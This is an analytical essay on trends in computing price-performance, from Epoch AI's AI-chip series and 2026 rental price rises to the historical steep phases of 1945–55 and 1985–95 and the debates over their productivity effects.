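| Quarter | Performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023, third | 0.87 | 0% |
| 2024, second | 0.98 | 0% |
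| 2024, fourth | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025, first | 1.60 | 47% |
| 2025, second | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025, third | 2.27 | 72% |
| 2025, fourth | 2.33 | 79% |

The steep phase after mid-2024, when the average roughly doubled each year, tracked the spread of one generation of chips, Blackwell. Growth had nearly stopped by the end of 2025, when the average rose only 2 or 3 percent in a quarter. Four-fifths of spending was already on Blackwell, so switching could add little more until the next generation arrived.

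The average rose 2.5-fold in the 2.75 years from the first quarter to the last, or about 40 percent a year. The log-linear fit gives 49 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66. The fit is higher mainly because the first quarter was unusual. Almost a third of that quarter's small total went to a mixed group of chips, including Google's, that offered far more per dollar than Nvidia's. This put the quarter's average nearly 30 percent above the fitted line, which lowers the growth measured from that point. The same first-to-last calculation gives 48 percent if it starts one quarter later. The interval is probably too narrow, because neighbouring quarters share most of their chips, so the twelve quarters contain much less information than twelve independent measurements would.

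Earlier in 2026 Epoch AI gave a figure of 37 percent a year, a doubling time of 2.2 years. It most likely came from Epoch AI's older series on leading data-centre chips. That series counts each chip once, at its release, so it tracks what manufacturers offered, whereas the new one tracks what buyers chose over a short period that ends just after a mass switch to better chips. The older series also differs in dividing the price of an eight-chip server by eight and in adjusting for inflation with a producer price index instead of consumer prices. The new method probably accounts for much of the increase from 37 to 49 percent, and 37 percent is still inside the new interval.

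### Which price, and the increases of 2026

Epoch AI's publications give several prices for the H100. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a launch price of $34,000, the price-performance series shows a fall from $30,000 to $26,000, and the table of chip sales uses $25,000 throughout. The highest price is 36 percent above the lowest, a gap equal to about a year of price-performance growth at the usual pace. None is clearly wrong, because large customers negotiate discounts and few contracts are public. But a study that used a launch price for one generation and a discounted price for the next would overstate the growth in price-performance.

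Many users rent chips instead of buying them, and rents have recently risen even as hardware performance per dollar has improved. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The computation that a rental dollar bought on this chip fell by 28 percent in those five months. If hardware performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, it takes about ten months to offset such a rise. Rents had fallen in the 2010s. AI Impacts found that the price of one rented cloud machine fell by almost half between April 2015 and October 2017.

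Rents were still rising in the autumn of 2026. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reported that the cloud company Nebius would charge 17 to 21 percent more for four Nvidia models from October 1. Measured rents also depend heavily on the source of the price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared that transaction price with a median advertised rate of $3.53, 29 percent higher, for mid-October. Bergal's launch and retail prices and Intel's list prices raised the same problem.

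Memory also became scarce. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and Epoch AI thinks it may have been the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Demand for AI chips also raised memory prices for makers of phones, cars and game consoles. SemiAnalysis reports sharp price increases for ordinary memory, fibre-optic cables and gas turbines.

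Epoch AI's price-performance series ends in 2025, so it leaves out the price increases of 2026. In November 2026 Epoch AI still gave the growth rate as 49 percent, but that figure is for purchases made between 2023 and 2025. Rents mostly reflect scarcity and could fall again when supply catches up, but computing has become more expensive for anyone who needs to rent it in the meantime.

### Number formats

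As a rough rule, halving the number of bits in each number doubles a chip's speed. Nvidia added direct support for 16-bit numbers to its data-centre chips in 2016. A year later it introduced tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, an operation AI models use constantly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores made chips about ten times as fast. The most important choice in this field is probably whether to count that jump as part of the trend.

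Epoch AI tracks each number format separately and finds that 16-bit speed grew 36 percent a year, with an additional gain from tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the formats into one series, using 32-bit speeds for the years before Nvidia's chips supported 16-bit numbers and tensor-core speeds once those exist, and find growth of 62.3 percent a year. They argue that the gain was real because users moved to the new units. AI developers did, but programmers whose calculations can't use tensor cores did not benefit from them.

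Measured per dollar, Nvidia's data-centre chips have almost any doubling time one likes. These are the rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues found across all models, at launch prices without an adjustment for inflation:

| What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations, with sparsity | 49.7% | 1.7 years |
| 16-bit operations | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit operations | 31.3% | 2.5 years |
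| Memory capacity | 9.0% | 8.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 9.2 years |
| 64-bit operations, on chips with few 64-bit units | 4.9% | 14.4 years |

"Sparsity" is a shortcut that doubles a chip's theoretical speed if at least two of every four numbers are zero. The last row matters to scientists, who often need 64-bit numbers for accurate simulations. Nvidia has devoted less and less chip space to 64-bit work, and its 2025 flagship, the B300, has so few 64-bit units that AMD's rival chip is about 63 times as fast at it. Over 18 years, the growth rates compound to gains of about 470-fold for 16-bit operations and 2.4-fold for 64-bit operations.

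Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds for every chip. This makes old and new chips comparable, but it leaves out the units that AI developers now use most.

Comparing two famous chips can mislead for the same reason. Epoch AI notes that the H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as the P100 of 2016 and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which implies a doubling time of 1.5 years. The same overview gives a general doubling time of 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which would bring only a fivefold gain in six years. Tensor cores and shorter number formats arrived between the two chips, which probably explains most of the difference.

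This source of growth is running out. Common number formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. Halving the format three times, from 32 bits to 4, multiplies speed by about eight. Spread over a decade, that adds about 23 percent a year to the number of operations a dollar buys. A forecaster who extends the past trend assumes that this gain will continue.

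Epoch AI's 2026 series multiplies speed by bits, which is meant to remove this effect but does so only partly. Nvidia's B300 runs 4-bit operations about three times as fast as 8-bit ones, not twice as fast, so it scores 56 percent higher when rated at 4 bits (14,000 × 4 = 56,000) than at 8 bits (4,500 × 8 = 36,000). The GB300, from the same generation, took more than half of all spending at the end of 2025. If its rating comes from its 4-bit speed, rating it at 8 bits would lower the average for that quarter from 2.3 to about 1.9. A developer who can use 4-bit numbers would object instead that multiplying by bits hides a real gain in useful operations.

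### Peak speed and achieved speed

Nearly all of these studies use theoretical peak speeds, because no benchmark covers every chip since 2006. Peak speed assumes that every unit is busy all the time. In 2017 AI Impacts guessed that real performance was lower than peak by a roughly constant factor, which would leave the growth rate unchanged. The PassMark figures seemed to support this guess.

The factor may not have stayed constant, because a processor can work on numbers only as fast as memory delivers them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed grew 32.5 percent a year faster than memory bandwidth. In some tasks, including much of generating text with a language model, the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. For those tasks, the 7.8 percent growth in bandwidth per dollar could be a better guide than the 40.8 percent growth in operations per dollar.

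In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running AI models that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. The peak 8-bit computing power of the chips had grown only 2.6-fold, so each unit of it delivered about 1.8 times as much useful work as a year before. This is probably because of better software and better connections between chips, which peak computing power doesn't measure. A series based on peak computing power can therefore miss more than half of a year's growth in useful output.

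### Margins and running costs

The price of an AI chip is several times the cost of making it. Epoch AI estimates that four designers spent about $53 billion on chip components in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion that year on the chips in its price-performance series. The two figures cover slightly different sets of chips, but components seem to account for roughly a quarter of the price. A change in Nvidia's margins could therefore distort the series, as changes in Intel's may have distorted the price indexes for processors.

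Margins also affect comparisons between companies. Google's TPU v6e, which the series counts near its production cost, delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. If Google had sold the chip for more than two and a half times what it cost to produce, the GB300 would have delivered more per dollar. Margins matter more now that Google and its partner Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs to other companies, whose purchases will enter the data at market prices.

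Running costs are small relative to the price of expensive chips. An H100 draws 700 watts at full load. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of continuous use cost about $2,450, or 9 percent of its $26,000 price. Amazon's Trainium2 draws 500 watts and costs Amazon about $4,000, so four years of electricity add 44 percent to that cost. Including electricity would therefore narrow the apparent lead of chips that the series counts at cost. Cooling, networking and buildings add further costs for both chips.

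Whether running costs change the trend depends on how fast energy efficiency improves. According to Epoch AI's overview, computation per watt and computation per dollar have grown at about the same rate, which would leave the trend unchanged. But the overview gives efficiency growth as both 40 percent a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, and growth of 40 percent a year would mean a doubling every 2.1 years. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which fits the slower rate better. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per watt grew faster than performance per dollar, because launch prices rose much faster than power use. If they are right, electricity has become a smaller part of the total cost, and including it would make growth look slightly faster.

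### The price of an AI result

People who use AI want an answer to a question or a working piece of software, and the number of operations behind it matters to them only through the bill. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast that bill fell. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) it needed for a benchmark by the price per token. They did this for difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics and software repairs, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. They then estimated

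ln(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × year

The middle term accounts for quality, since better models cost more to run. It uses score ÷ (1 − score) because a gain from 90 to 95 percent is harder than one from 50 to 55. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score, so a c of −1.61 would mean the price falls to a fifth of its previous level each year. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

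At a fixed score, prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, halving every four to five months. The price of an operation in Epoch AI's series took about 20 months to halve. The results for science and mathematics are the most reliable. For software repairs, the study had only 21 prices from 19 models, too few to rule out the possibility that there was no progress. Including models that were not the best value cut the rate of decline almost in half.

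The rate also depended strongly on the score. Among science results, the price of reaching the best scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. An average of such different rates is sensitive to which models are in the sample. Applying it to a task that AI has been able to do for years would be risky, because the price of that task may be falling little faster than the price of the hardware.

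To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to these models, so competition should keep prices close to cost. They divided the price decline by the improvement in hardware, using an earlier Epoch AI estimate from Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024). The remainder, about threefold a year, is their estimate of progress in algorithms. With Epoch AI's newer hardware rate of 49 percent, it would be about 2.6-fold, so the conclusion does not depend much on the hardware estimate. On a logarithmic scale, hardware improving at 30 percent a year accounts for only 11 to 16 percent of the fall in price.

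Although results became cheaper, the cost to evaluators of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose over the same period because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Some cost thousands of dollars to test on the software repairs alone.

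## The first steep phase, 1945 to 1955

Between 1945 and 1955 the cost of a computation fell 90-fold, or about 45 percent a year in logarithmic terms, after hardly changing for a century. The decade suggests that rapid growth in price-performance is not enough to change society, since very few people used an electronic computer then. Mechanical calculators, by contrast, had already spread through offices while the cost of computation was almost flat.

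### How many computers there were

At the end of 1950 the United States had only a handful of working electronic computers. *Military Roots*, a chapter of Kenneth Flamm's history *Creating the Computer*, describes several of them. The ENIAC was built to calculate artillery tables for the Army. The National Bureau of Standards had finished the SEAC that spring as a stopgap because other projects were late, and the Navy's codebreakers had just received a machine called Atlas. According to the Office of Naval Research's *A Survey of Automatic Digital Computers* (1953), many machines still being designed in 1950 were in operation three years later.

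Estimates of the number of computers in 1955 differ more than tenfold, mostly because they define "computer" differently. Wonder's *Installed Base of Computers from 1955 to 2015*, a compilation by a research service, reports 240 mainframes worth $180 million. Ciardiello (2009), in *1955 computer survey in US*, cites a June 1955 magazine report of nearly 2,800 digital computers, with about 1,700 more on order for business use. This count probably includes simpler punched-card calculators; IBM installed about 250 of one type alone between 1949 and 1952. An Army survey described in Linda Hall Library's *New Acquisition A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems 1955* lists 88 computers, but these are probably designs rather than individual machines.

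A total in the low hundreds fits the production records best. IBM had built 19 of its model 701 computers by 1954, and Remington Rand eventually built 46 UNIVACs, the best-known commercial computer of the time. Numbers then rose quickly. *Analysis and Trends* (1961), part of a later survey by the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, reports that manufacturers had produced several thousand large systems and had orders for thousands more.

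Most of the early machines were used for government work. The military or its contractors paid for the first computers of most American manufacturers. The main civilian example was the UNIVAC that the Census Bureau acquired in 1951. According to the Bureau's *UNIVAC I*, the machine tabulated part of the 1950 population census and all of the 1954 economic census. By 1961, BRL found computers being used for payrolls, stock control, bank accounting and travel reservations. The federal government probably owned only a minority of computers by then, since the U.S. House of Representatives' *Use of Electronic Data Processing Equipment* lists 524 federal computers in June 1960.

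### The calculator boom

Mechanical calculators had spread much more widely half a century earlier. These are Nordhaus's estimates of the total number ever made:

| End of year | Calculating machines made to date |
|---|---|
| 1880 | 690 |
| 1890 | 1,500 |
| 1900 | 8,200 |
| 1910 | 130,000 |
| 1920 | 910,000 |

Between 1890 and 1920 the total grew about 600-fold, doubling roughly every three years. Yet the machines' price-performance barely improved. A million computations cost $146 on the median machine of the late nineteenth century and $92 on the median machine of 1900–39, both in 2006 prices.

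Much of the change was in ease of use. The arithmometer, a French calculator patented in 1820, could do all four arithmetic operations, but it was as big as an upright piano and users had to set each number with levers. Only about 500 existed by 1865. Nordhaus tried a variant and gave up after an hour without completing an addition. In the mid-1880s Dorr Felt and William Burroughs designed machines with a grid of keys, which made entering numbers much faster, at a time when growing businesses needed quicker and more accurate bookkeeping.

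A buyer also gained far more from getting a first calculator than from replacing an old one with a newer model. By Nordhaus's figures, a million computations cost $458 by hand and about a fifth of that on a typical machine of 1900–39. Every office that switched from hand calculation got this gain, whether or not calculators were still improving. In the 1909 Burroughs test, a clerk added figures six times as fast with a machine, which would save more than eight hours for a clerk who spent ten hours a week on addition. The test came from the manufacturer's sales literature and covered the task that suited the machine best, so the gain in ordinary office work was probably smaller.

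Punched-card machines also spread during the flat phase. In a government test in 1889, Herman Hollerith's tabulator counted 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, and the Census Bureau's predecessor used such machines for the 1890 census. In the 1930s the new Social Security system ordered so many punched-card machines that it helped IBM through the Depression. The government could therefore keep records on millions of workers before electronic computers existed.

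A small number of electronic computers could add a lot of computing capacity, even with so many calculators already in offices. Nordhaus rates the median machine of 1900–39 at about 18 times the speed of hand calculation and the median machine of the 1950s at about 118,000 times. On those figures, fewer than 140 of the later machines could do as much arithmetic as all 910,000 calculators made by 1920. Total capacity may therefore have jumped during the 1950s, but the new capacity was in a few hundred computer rooms, while calculators had reached hundreds of thousands of desks.

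### Clerks and human computers

Electronic computers most directly threatened the jobs of human computers, people who did long calculations by hand or with a desk calculator. Human computers had been calculating the Army's artillery tables, which the ENIAC was built to produce. Some of them moved to the new machines, including the ENIAC's first six programmers. But the occupation was small, so its decline had little effect on total employment.

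Clerks did much more of the country's arithmetic, and their numbers kept growing. US censuses counted fewer than 1 million clerical workers in 1900, more than 3 million in 1920, about 7 million in 1950 and more than 9 million in 1960. Calculators and computers may still have reduced the number of clerks needed for a given amount of bookkeeping, but if so, the growth in paperwork more than offset the reduction. Neither period had a sudden fall in clerical employment that might mark a threshold.

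### Why such a fast improvement had so little effect

Nordhaus attributes the weak economic effect to how little equipment there was. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000. Because an input's effect on growth depends on its share, the same rate of improvement added about 23 times as much to growth in 2000 as in 1945. In 1900, calculating machines made up 0.005 percent of the capital stock, about a twentieth of their 1945 share.

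A rough calculation shows how small the effect on economic growth was. If all capital earns 30 percent of income, and computing equipment earns in proportion to its value, computing equipment earned 0.03 percent of income in 1945. Improvement of 45 percent a year would then add 0.0003 × 45, or about 0.014 percentage points, to annual economic growth. At that rate, it would take more than seventy years to raise output by 1 percent. With computing equipment's share of income in 2000, the same improvement would add about 0.3 percentage points a year.

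Even the 1945 figure is probably too high, because almost all of that 0.1 percent was ordinary office machinery, which was improving slowly. Electronic computers were improving rapidly, but hardly any existed. However, using computers' share of capital understates their share of income, because equipment that goes out of date quickly has to earn more each year per dollar of its value than a building does. Correcting for this might double or triple the result, which would still be too small to detect in economic statistics.

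Nordhaus adds that the value of an extra computation probably fell about as fast as its cost. Users do their most valuable calculations first and turn to less important ones as computing becomes cheaper, so a 90-fold fall in cost does not make them 90 times better off.

The speed at which a technology improves is a poor guide to its importance. Relative to wages, the price of electricity fell 6 percent a year in the half-century after its introduction, while the price of computing power fell 47 percent a year in the six decades after the Second World War. Yet electricity had transformed factories and homes by the middle of the twentieth century, when few people had ever seen a computer.

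The capital-share argument is limited, however, because the share depends on past improvement. Businesses bought so many computers by 2000 partly because prices had fallen so far, including during the first steep phase. If costs had started falling only in 1955 and then followed the same path, cheap computers would have arrived about ten years later. The early improvement therefore had large effects, but most came decades later and also depended on all the improvement in between, so they are not evidence of a threshold around 1950.

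### Computing power per hour worked

Nordhaus also estimated how much computing power was available for each hour of work in the United States, in multiples of what one person can do by hand. It was about 0.001 in 1900, about 1 by the middle of the century and about a trillion in 2005.

The first increase was a thousandfold over fifty years, or a doubling every five years. Since calculators improved slowly, most of this growth must have come from making more of them, with a small part coming from the first computers at the end of the period. From 1950 to 2005 the doubling time was about 1.4 years, and most of the growth came from better machines.

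The United States reached a value of 1 at about the time of the first steep phase, meaning that its machines could do about as much arithmetic as its entire workforce could if everyone calculated by hand all day. No abrupt change in the economy followed, though this might seem a natural threshold. One reason is that most people's work involved little arithmetic, so matching the whole workforce at it did not make machines a substitute for most workers. The comparison also does not account for who could use the machines or what they could be programmed to do.

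### Codebreaking, nuclear weapons and air defence

The best case for a threshold comes from the military, where a calculation could be worthless if it came late. In early 1942 the German navy modified its Enigma cipher machines, multiplying the number of possible keys by 26. According to *Military Roots*, work that had taken Allied codebreakers a day now took a month, by which time a submarine's reported position was useless. A modest change in speed therefore determined whether the Allies read the messages in time or got almost nothing from them.

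This was a real threshold, but the Allies crossed it without electronic computers. They regained access in 1942 with the help of captured code books, careless German procedures and their existing electromechanical machines. British engineers had tried to speed up their machines with electronics but had not succeeded by the end of that year.

Electronics succeeded against a different cipher, which the German army used for high-level messages. The first Colossus, a British codebreaking machine with 1,500 vacuum tubes, was working by the end of 1943, and ten of an improved version were in use when the war ended. These machines let the codebreakers read important messages quickly enough to act on them. However, this happened before the steep phase, and the codebreakers wanted speed at almost any price. Their success is evidence of the value of fast computation to one institution in wartime, not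 that cheaper computation changed society.

Early computers mattered more for the hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb. The ENIAC was not ready for testing until November 1945, so it played no part in the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, before it had a working electronic computer. The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Physicists from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had used the ENIAC for hydrogen bomb calculations from the winter of 1945–46, and the laboratory later built its own computer. If these calculations were essential, early computers had a very large effect on the world through a single institution. But the computers may only have saved time, and it is hard to know how much.

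In air defence, a new threat raised demand for computers, even though the computer involved was very expensive. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began Whirlwind in 1944 as a flight simulator for the Navy. For the 1949 budget year, MIT asked for almost $1.5 million, about 80 percent of the Office of Naval Research's budget for mathematics. A review panel concluded in 1950 that the computer had no suitable mission. By then the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb, and the Korean War soon added to fears of an attack. The Air Force took over most of the funding because it needed a computer fast enough to track approaching bombers. Whirlwind became the basis for SAGE, the computerized air defence system the United States developed during the 1950s.

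### The founding of an industry

The steep phase also created the computer industry, although at first the industry depended more on government money than on falling costs. *Military Roots* estimates that the US government was spending $15–20 million a year on computer research and development by 1950. BRL puts the country's investment in computing equipment at $10 million a year in 1953. If both estimates are right, the government was spending more on developing computers in 1950 than all American buyers spent on computing equipment in 1953.

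Many established companies doubted that there was a commercial market for computers. IBM's managers shared this view until the Korean War, when a survey of government needs persuaded them to build the 701. IBM rented the 701 out for $20,000 a month. The company approved the smaller 650 partly because its Washington office promised to sell fifty to the government. The 650 was announced in 1953 and became the first mass-produced computer, with more than a thousand sold.

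Some businesses wanted computers early. The market-research company A. C. Nielsen and the insurer Prudential had both ordered UNIVACs by 1949. When Remington Rand bought the struggling firm that was building the machines, it tried to cancel all the firm's contracts. According to History of Computer Communications, the two companies reluctantly agreed, but the Census Bureau refused, forcing Remington Rand to deliver. A single government customer may therefore have brought forward the start of commercial computing, though probably not by long, because so many other projects were under way.

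The change was large and fairly sudden for the companies involved. About eighty organizations made computers in the United States during the 1950s. BRL reports that annual investment in computing equipment rose tenfold between 1953 and 1956, to $100 million, and had passed $1 billion by 1961. As a share of US output, this investment rose from about 0.003 percent to about 0.2 percent. Most of the increase came after 1955, when costs were falling slightly more slowly than in the first steep phase.

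## The second steep phase, 1985 to 1995, and the productivity gains that followed

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists came to call this the Solow paradox. By Nordhaus's index, the cost of computing was then halving in less than a year, faster than in any other period. In 1995, US productivity growth doubled. This episode is the best evidence that a steep phase changed the economy. But productivity growth fell back after about 2004, although computing was still getting cheaper.

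Labour productivity in US businesses outside farming grew 1.56 percent a year from 1974 to 1995, 3.06 percent from 1995 to 2004, and 1.56 percent from 2004 to 2012, according to Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013). Output per hour doubles every 44 years at the lower rate and every 23 at the higher. By 2004, the nine years of faster growth had left output per hour about 14 percent higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. Productivity had grown almost as fast, at 2.8 percent a year, from 1947 to 1973, when computers were a much smaller part of the economy.

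Few people noticed the acceleration when it began. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh traced how the official figures changed in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (2007). In early 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity had grown 0.8 percent in 1996. A year later it raised that estimate to 1.9 percent, and by 2007 the estimate for 1996 was 2.7 percent. In 1997 the Congressional Budget Office projected productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year for the next decade, and by 2001 it was projecting 2.7 percent.

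The delay between the steep phase and the productivity gains depends on which price index is used. In Nordhaus's index, costs began falling rapidly around 1985, and productivity responded about ten years later. *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (Gordon, 2000) reports that the official price index for computer hardware fell 14.7 percent a year from 1987 to 1995 and 31.2 percent a year from 1996 to 1999. By that measure, the steep phase and the productivity gains began together. Most studies of the gains use the official prices.

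### How growth accounting divides the gains

To find out how much of the acceleration came from information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communications equipment, economists split the growth of output per hour into parts:

growth of output per hour = sum over all kinds of capital of (income share × growth of that capital per hour worked) + contribution of labour quality + growth of multifactor productivity

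Multifactor productivity is the growth that remains after accounting for capital and labour. It includes better technology and organisation, along with any errors in the other terms.

IT appears in this equation twice. Using IT adds to the capital term, as when a bank buys more computers for each hour its staff work, and making IT adds to multifactor productivity, as when a factory makes better computers from the same inputs.

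The contribution from use depends on computers' share of income, which nobody can observe directly, because firms don't record what each machine earns. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimated it by assuming that firms invest until every kind of capital earns the same net return:

income share = (net return + depreciation + yearly fall in price) × value of the stock ÷ total income

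For a personal computer in 1997, the net return was about 4 percent, depreciation 30 percent and the fall in price 34 percent. A computer worth $1,000 therefore had to earn $680 that year to be as good an investment as a building.

They estimated the contribution from making IT by inferring productivity from prices. If chips become much cheaper relative to other goods while chip makers' costs don't fall, the chip makers must be getting more efficient. By this reasoning, multifactor productivity in semiconductors grew 45 percent a year from 1996 to 1999. Chips were worth 0.9 percent of business output, so this growth added about 0.41 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the business sector.

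Shrinking profit margins could distort this estimate, as they can distort the price indexes. But net profit at Intel, the largest chip maker, rose from an average of 20 percent of sales in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99. This is evidence that falling margins don't explain the rapid price declines of those years, at least for Intel.

### How much came from information technology

The table shows how three studies divide the acceleration, in percentage points a year.

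| | Oliner and Sichel | Jorgenson and colleagues | Byrne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 1991–95 | 1973–95 | 1974–95 |
| Later period | 1996–99 | 1995–2000 | 1995–2004 |
| Total acceleration | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.50 |
| From using IT | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| From making IT | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| From everything else | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.77 |

IT accounts for almost 80 percent of the acceleration in the first two studies but only half in the third, probably mainly because the third continues to 2004. (Oliner and Sichel's own summary gives two-thirds, because it leaves out chips that went into products other than computers.) Jorgenson and colleagues found that productivity growth rose from 2.7 percent a year in 1995–2000 to 3.1 percent in 2000–05. But IT explained only 24 percent of the increase from the 1973–95 rate, partly because growth in IT investment had slowed from 22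 percent a year in the late 1990s to less than 2 percent. Only the first half of the boom therefore fits a simple story in which cheap computers led to more computers and higher output.

Even in the first half, faster buying mattered as much as falling prices. The stock of computer hardware grew 17.5 percent a year in 1991–95 and 36 percent a year in 1996–99. Between those periods, its share of income rose from 1.4 to 1.8 percent, and its contribution to output growth rose from 0.24 to 0.62 percentage points a year. Although the early 1990s were part of Nordhaus's steep phase, the stock grew more slowly then than before 1990, when it grew 31 percent a year.

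The internet contributed little directly to the productivity gains. In a rough calculation, Oliner and Sichel took a high estimate of online sales in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online saved 10 percent of the cost. The saving came to $15 billion, or 0.2 percent of business output. Spread over four years, that is well under 0.1 percentage points a year.

These estimates depend on assumptions that economists disagree about. Oliner and Sichel estimated that computer hardware contributed 0.58 percentage points a year to output growth in 1996–98. Karl Whelan, who assumed that computers stay fully productive until their owners scrap them, got 0.82. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh got 0.36, partly because they assumed that new equipment takes a year to become useful. Michael Kiley, who subtracted the cost of disruption when firms install new machines, got −0.27 for 1985–98.

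### Gordon's objection and the evidence from trade

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, accepted that productivity growth had accelerated but thought that computers had done little for the firms that used them. Productivity tends to rise in a boom because output grows before firms hire more workers. Gordon estimated that this effect accounted for 0.54 points of the 1.35-point acceleration between 1972–95 and 1995–99. Changes in price measurement and in the workforce accounted for another 0.19. Of the remaining 0.62, a little over half came from the use of more computers and the rest from productivity gains in making them. He found no contribution from better methods in other industries.

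Outside durable manufacturing, the sector that makes computers, cars and machinery, Gordon found that underlying productivity growth had risen by only 0.05 points, less than the extra computers alone should have added. Durable manufacturing was only 12 percent of the economy, and more than three-quarters of all computers were in trade, finance, property and other services. Gordon concluded that the Solow paradox still held for most computer users.

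Gordon attributed this to diminishing returns, because computing power grows exponentially but people have a fixed amount of time to use it, so each improvement is worth less. He also argued that much use of the internet replaced existing activities, such as watching television or going to the public library, and that many companies built websites only to defend their market share. He found that purchases had responded more strongly to falling prices before 1987 than after 1995, the opposite of what would be expected if the internet had created a large new need for computing.

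The 2001 recession tested the claim that much of the productivity gain came from the boom. Output growth slowed from 4.8 percent a year in 1995–2000 to 2.9 percent in 2000–05, yet productivity growth rose. This makes a large temporary effect in the late 1990s less plausible, though cost-cutting may have helped keep productivity growing. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) discuss whether pressure on profits led firms to restructure and do the same work with fewer people.

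Industry data also weakened Gordon's claim about where the gains occurred. In *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, Kevin Stiroh of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that nearly all of the acceleration came from industries that made IT or used it intensively. The McKinsey Global Institute's *US Productivity Growth 1995–2000* (2001) traced most of it to six sectors, including retail and wholesale trade. It attributed much of the improvement in general retailing to Walmart, whose large stores, efficient warehouses and electronic links with suppliers forced competitors to improve.

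The productivity gains in trade are the best evidence that computers helped firms outside the computer industry, but they are weaker evidence for a threshold in price-performance. Walmart's methods relied on computers, but also on management and store size, and rivals copied them because they were losing customers. Computers became cheaper in Europe too, yet the research reviews that Coyle and Hampton summarize found smaller productivity effects there than in the United States. If a particular level of price-performance had been enough to set off the acceleration, the acceleration should have happened in both places.

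### Tuomi's objection to the method

Ilkka Tuomi, a critic of Moore's law, argued in *Economic productivity in the Knowledge Society* (2004) that these methods can't measure the effect of IT at all. He thought IT was transforming the economy in ways that growth accounting could not capture.

One of Tuomi's reasons was that the method is partly circular. Real output depends on quality-adjusted price indexes, so technical progress in computers becomes economic growth by definition. Without the quality adjustment, he noted, the computer and chip industries had grown fairly slowly.

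He also argued that the statistics leave out much of what firms invest in. Spending on research, training and organisation may have been about $1 trillion a year in the United States, nearly as much as the $1.2 trillion of business investment that the national accounts recorded in 2001. Finally, growth accounting assumes that firms already allocate their money in the best possible way, but firms learn to use a new technology through experiments, many of which fail. No one has measured the $680 a year that a $1,000 computer should earn; the figure follows from this assumption. If firms bought too many computers in the late 1990s, the true figure was lower.

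The circularity matters most for the contribution from making IT. Without that contribution, productivity growth in the estimates of Byrne and colleagues is still 1.14 percentage points higher after 1995 than before. In industries that only use computers, a different price index would change the measured stock of machines but not the output of a shop or a bank, so it would mostly move growth between "using IT" and "everything else". Tuomi's criticism therefore casts more doubt on how economists divide the acceleration among its sources than on whether it happened.

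### Why the gains came late

The simplest explanation for the Solow paradox is the same as for the 1950s: there were too few computers to have a large effect. Between 1974 and 1990, hardware's share of business income was only about 1 percent, and it added about 0.3 percentage points a year to output growth. Oliner and Sichel concluded in 1994 that there was no puzzle, just unrealistic expectations. Their explanation requires no threshold, since hardware's contribution rises gradually with its income share. But it can't account for the sudden increase in multifactor productivity growth outside the IT industries, which Byrne and colleagues estimate went from 0.13 points a year before 1995 to 0.90 points afterwards.

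The economic historian Paul David suggested in 1990 that users need decades to learn what a new technology can do, and compared computers with electric motors. In steam-age factories, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners just replaced the engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange the factory around the flow of work instead of the shafts. Productivity growth in US manufacturing accelerated in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

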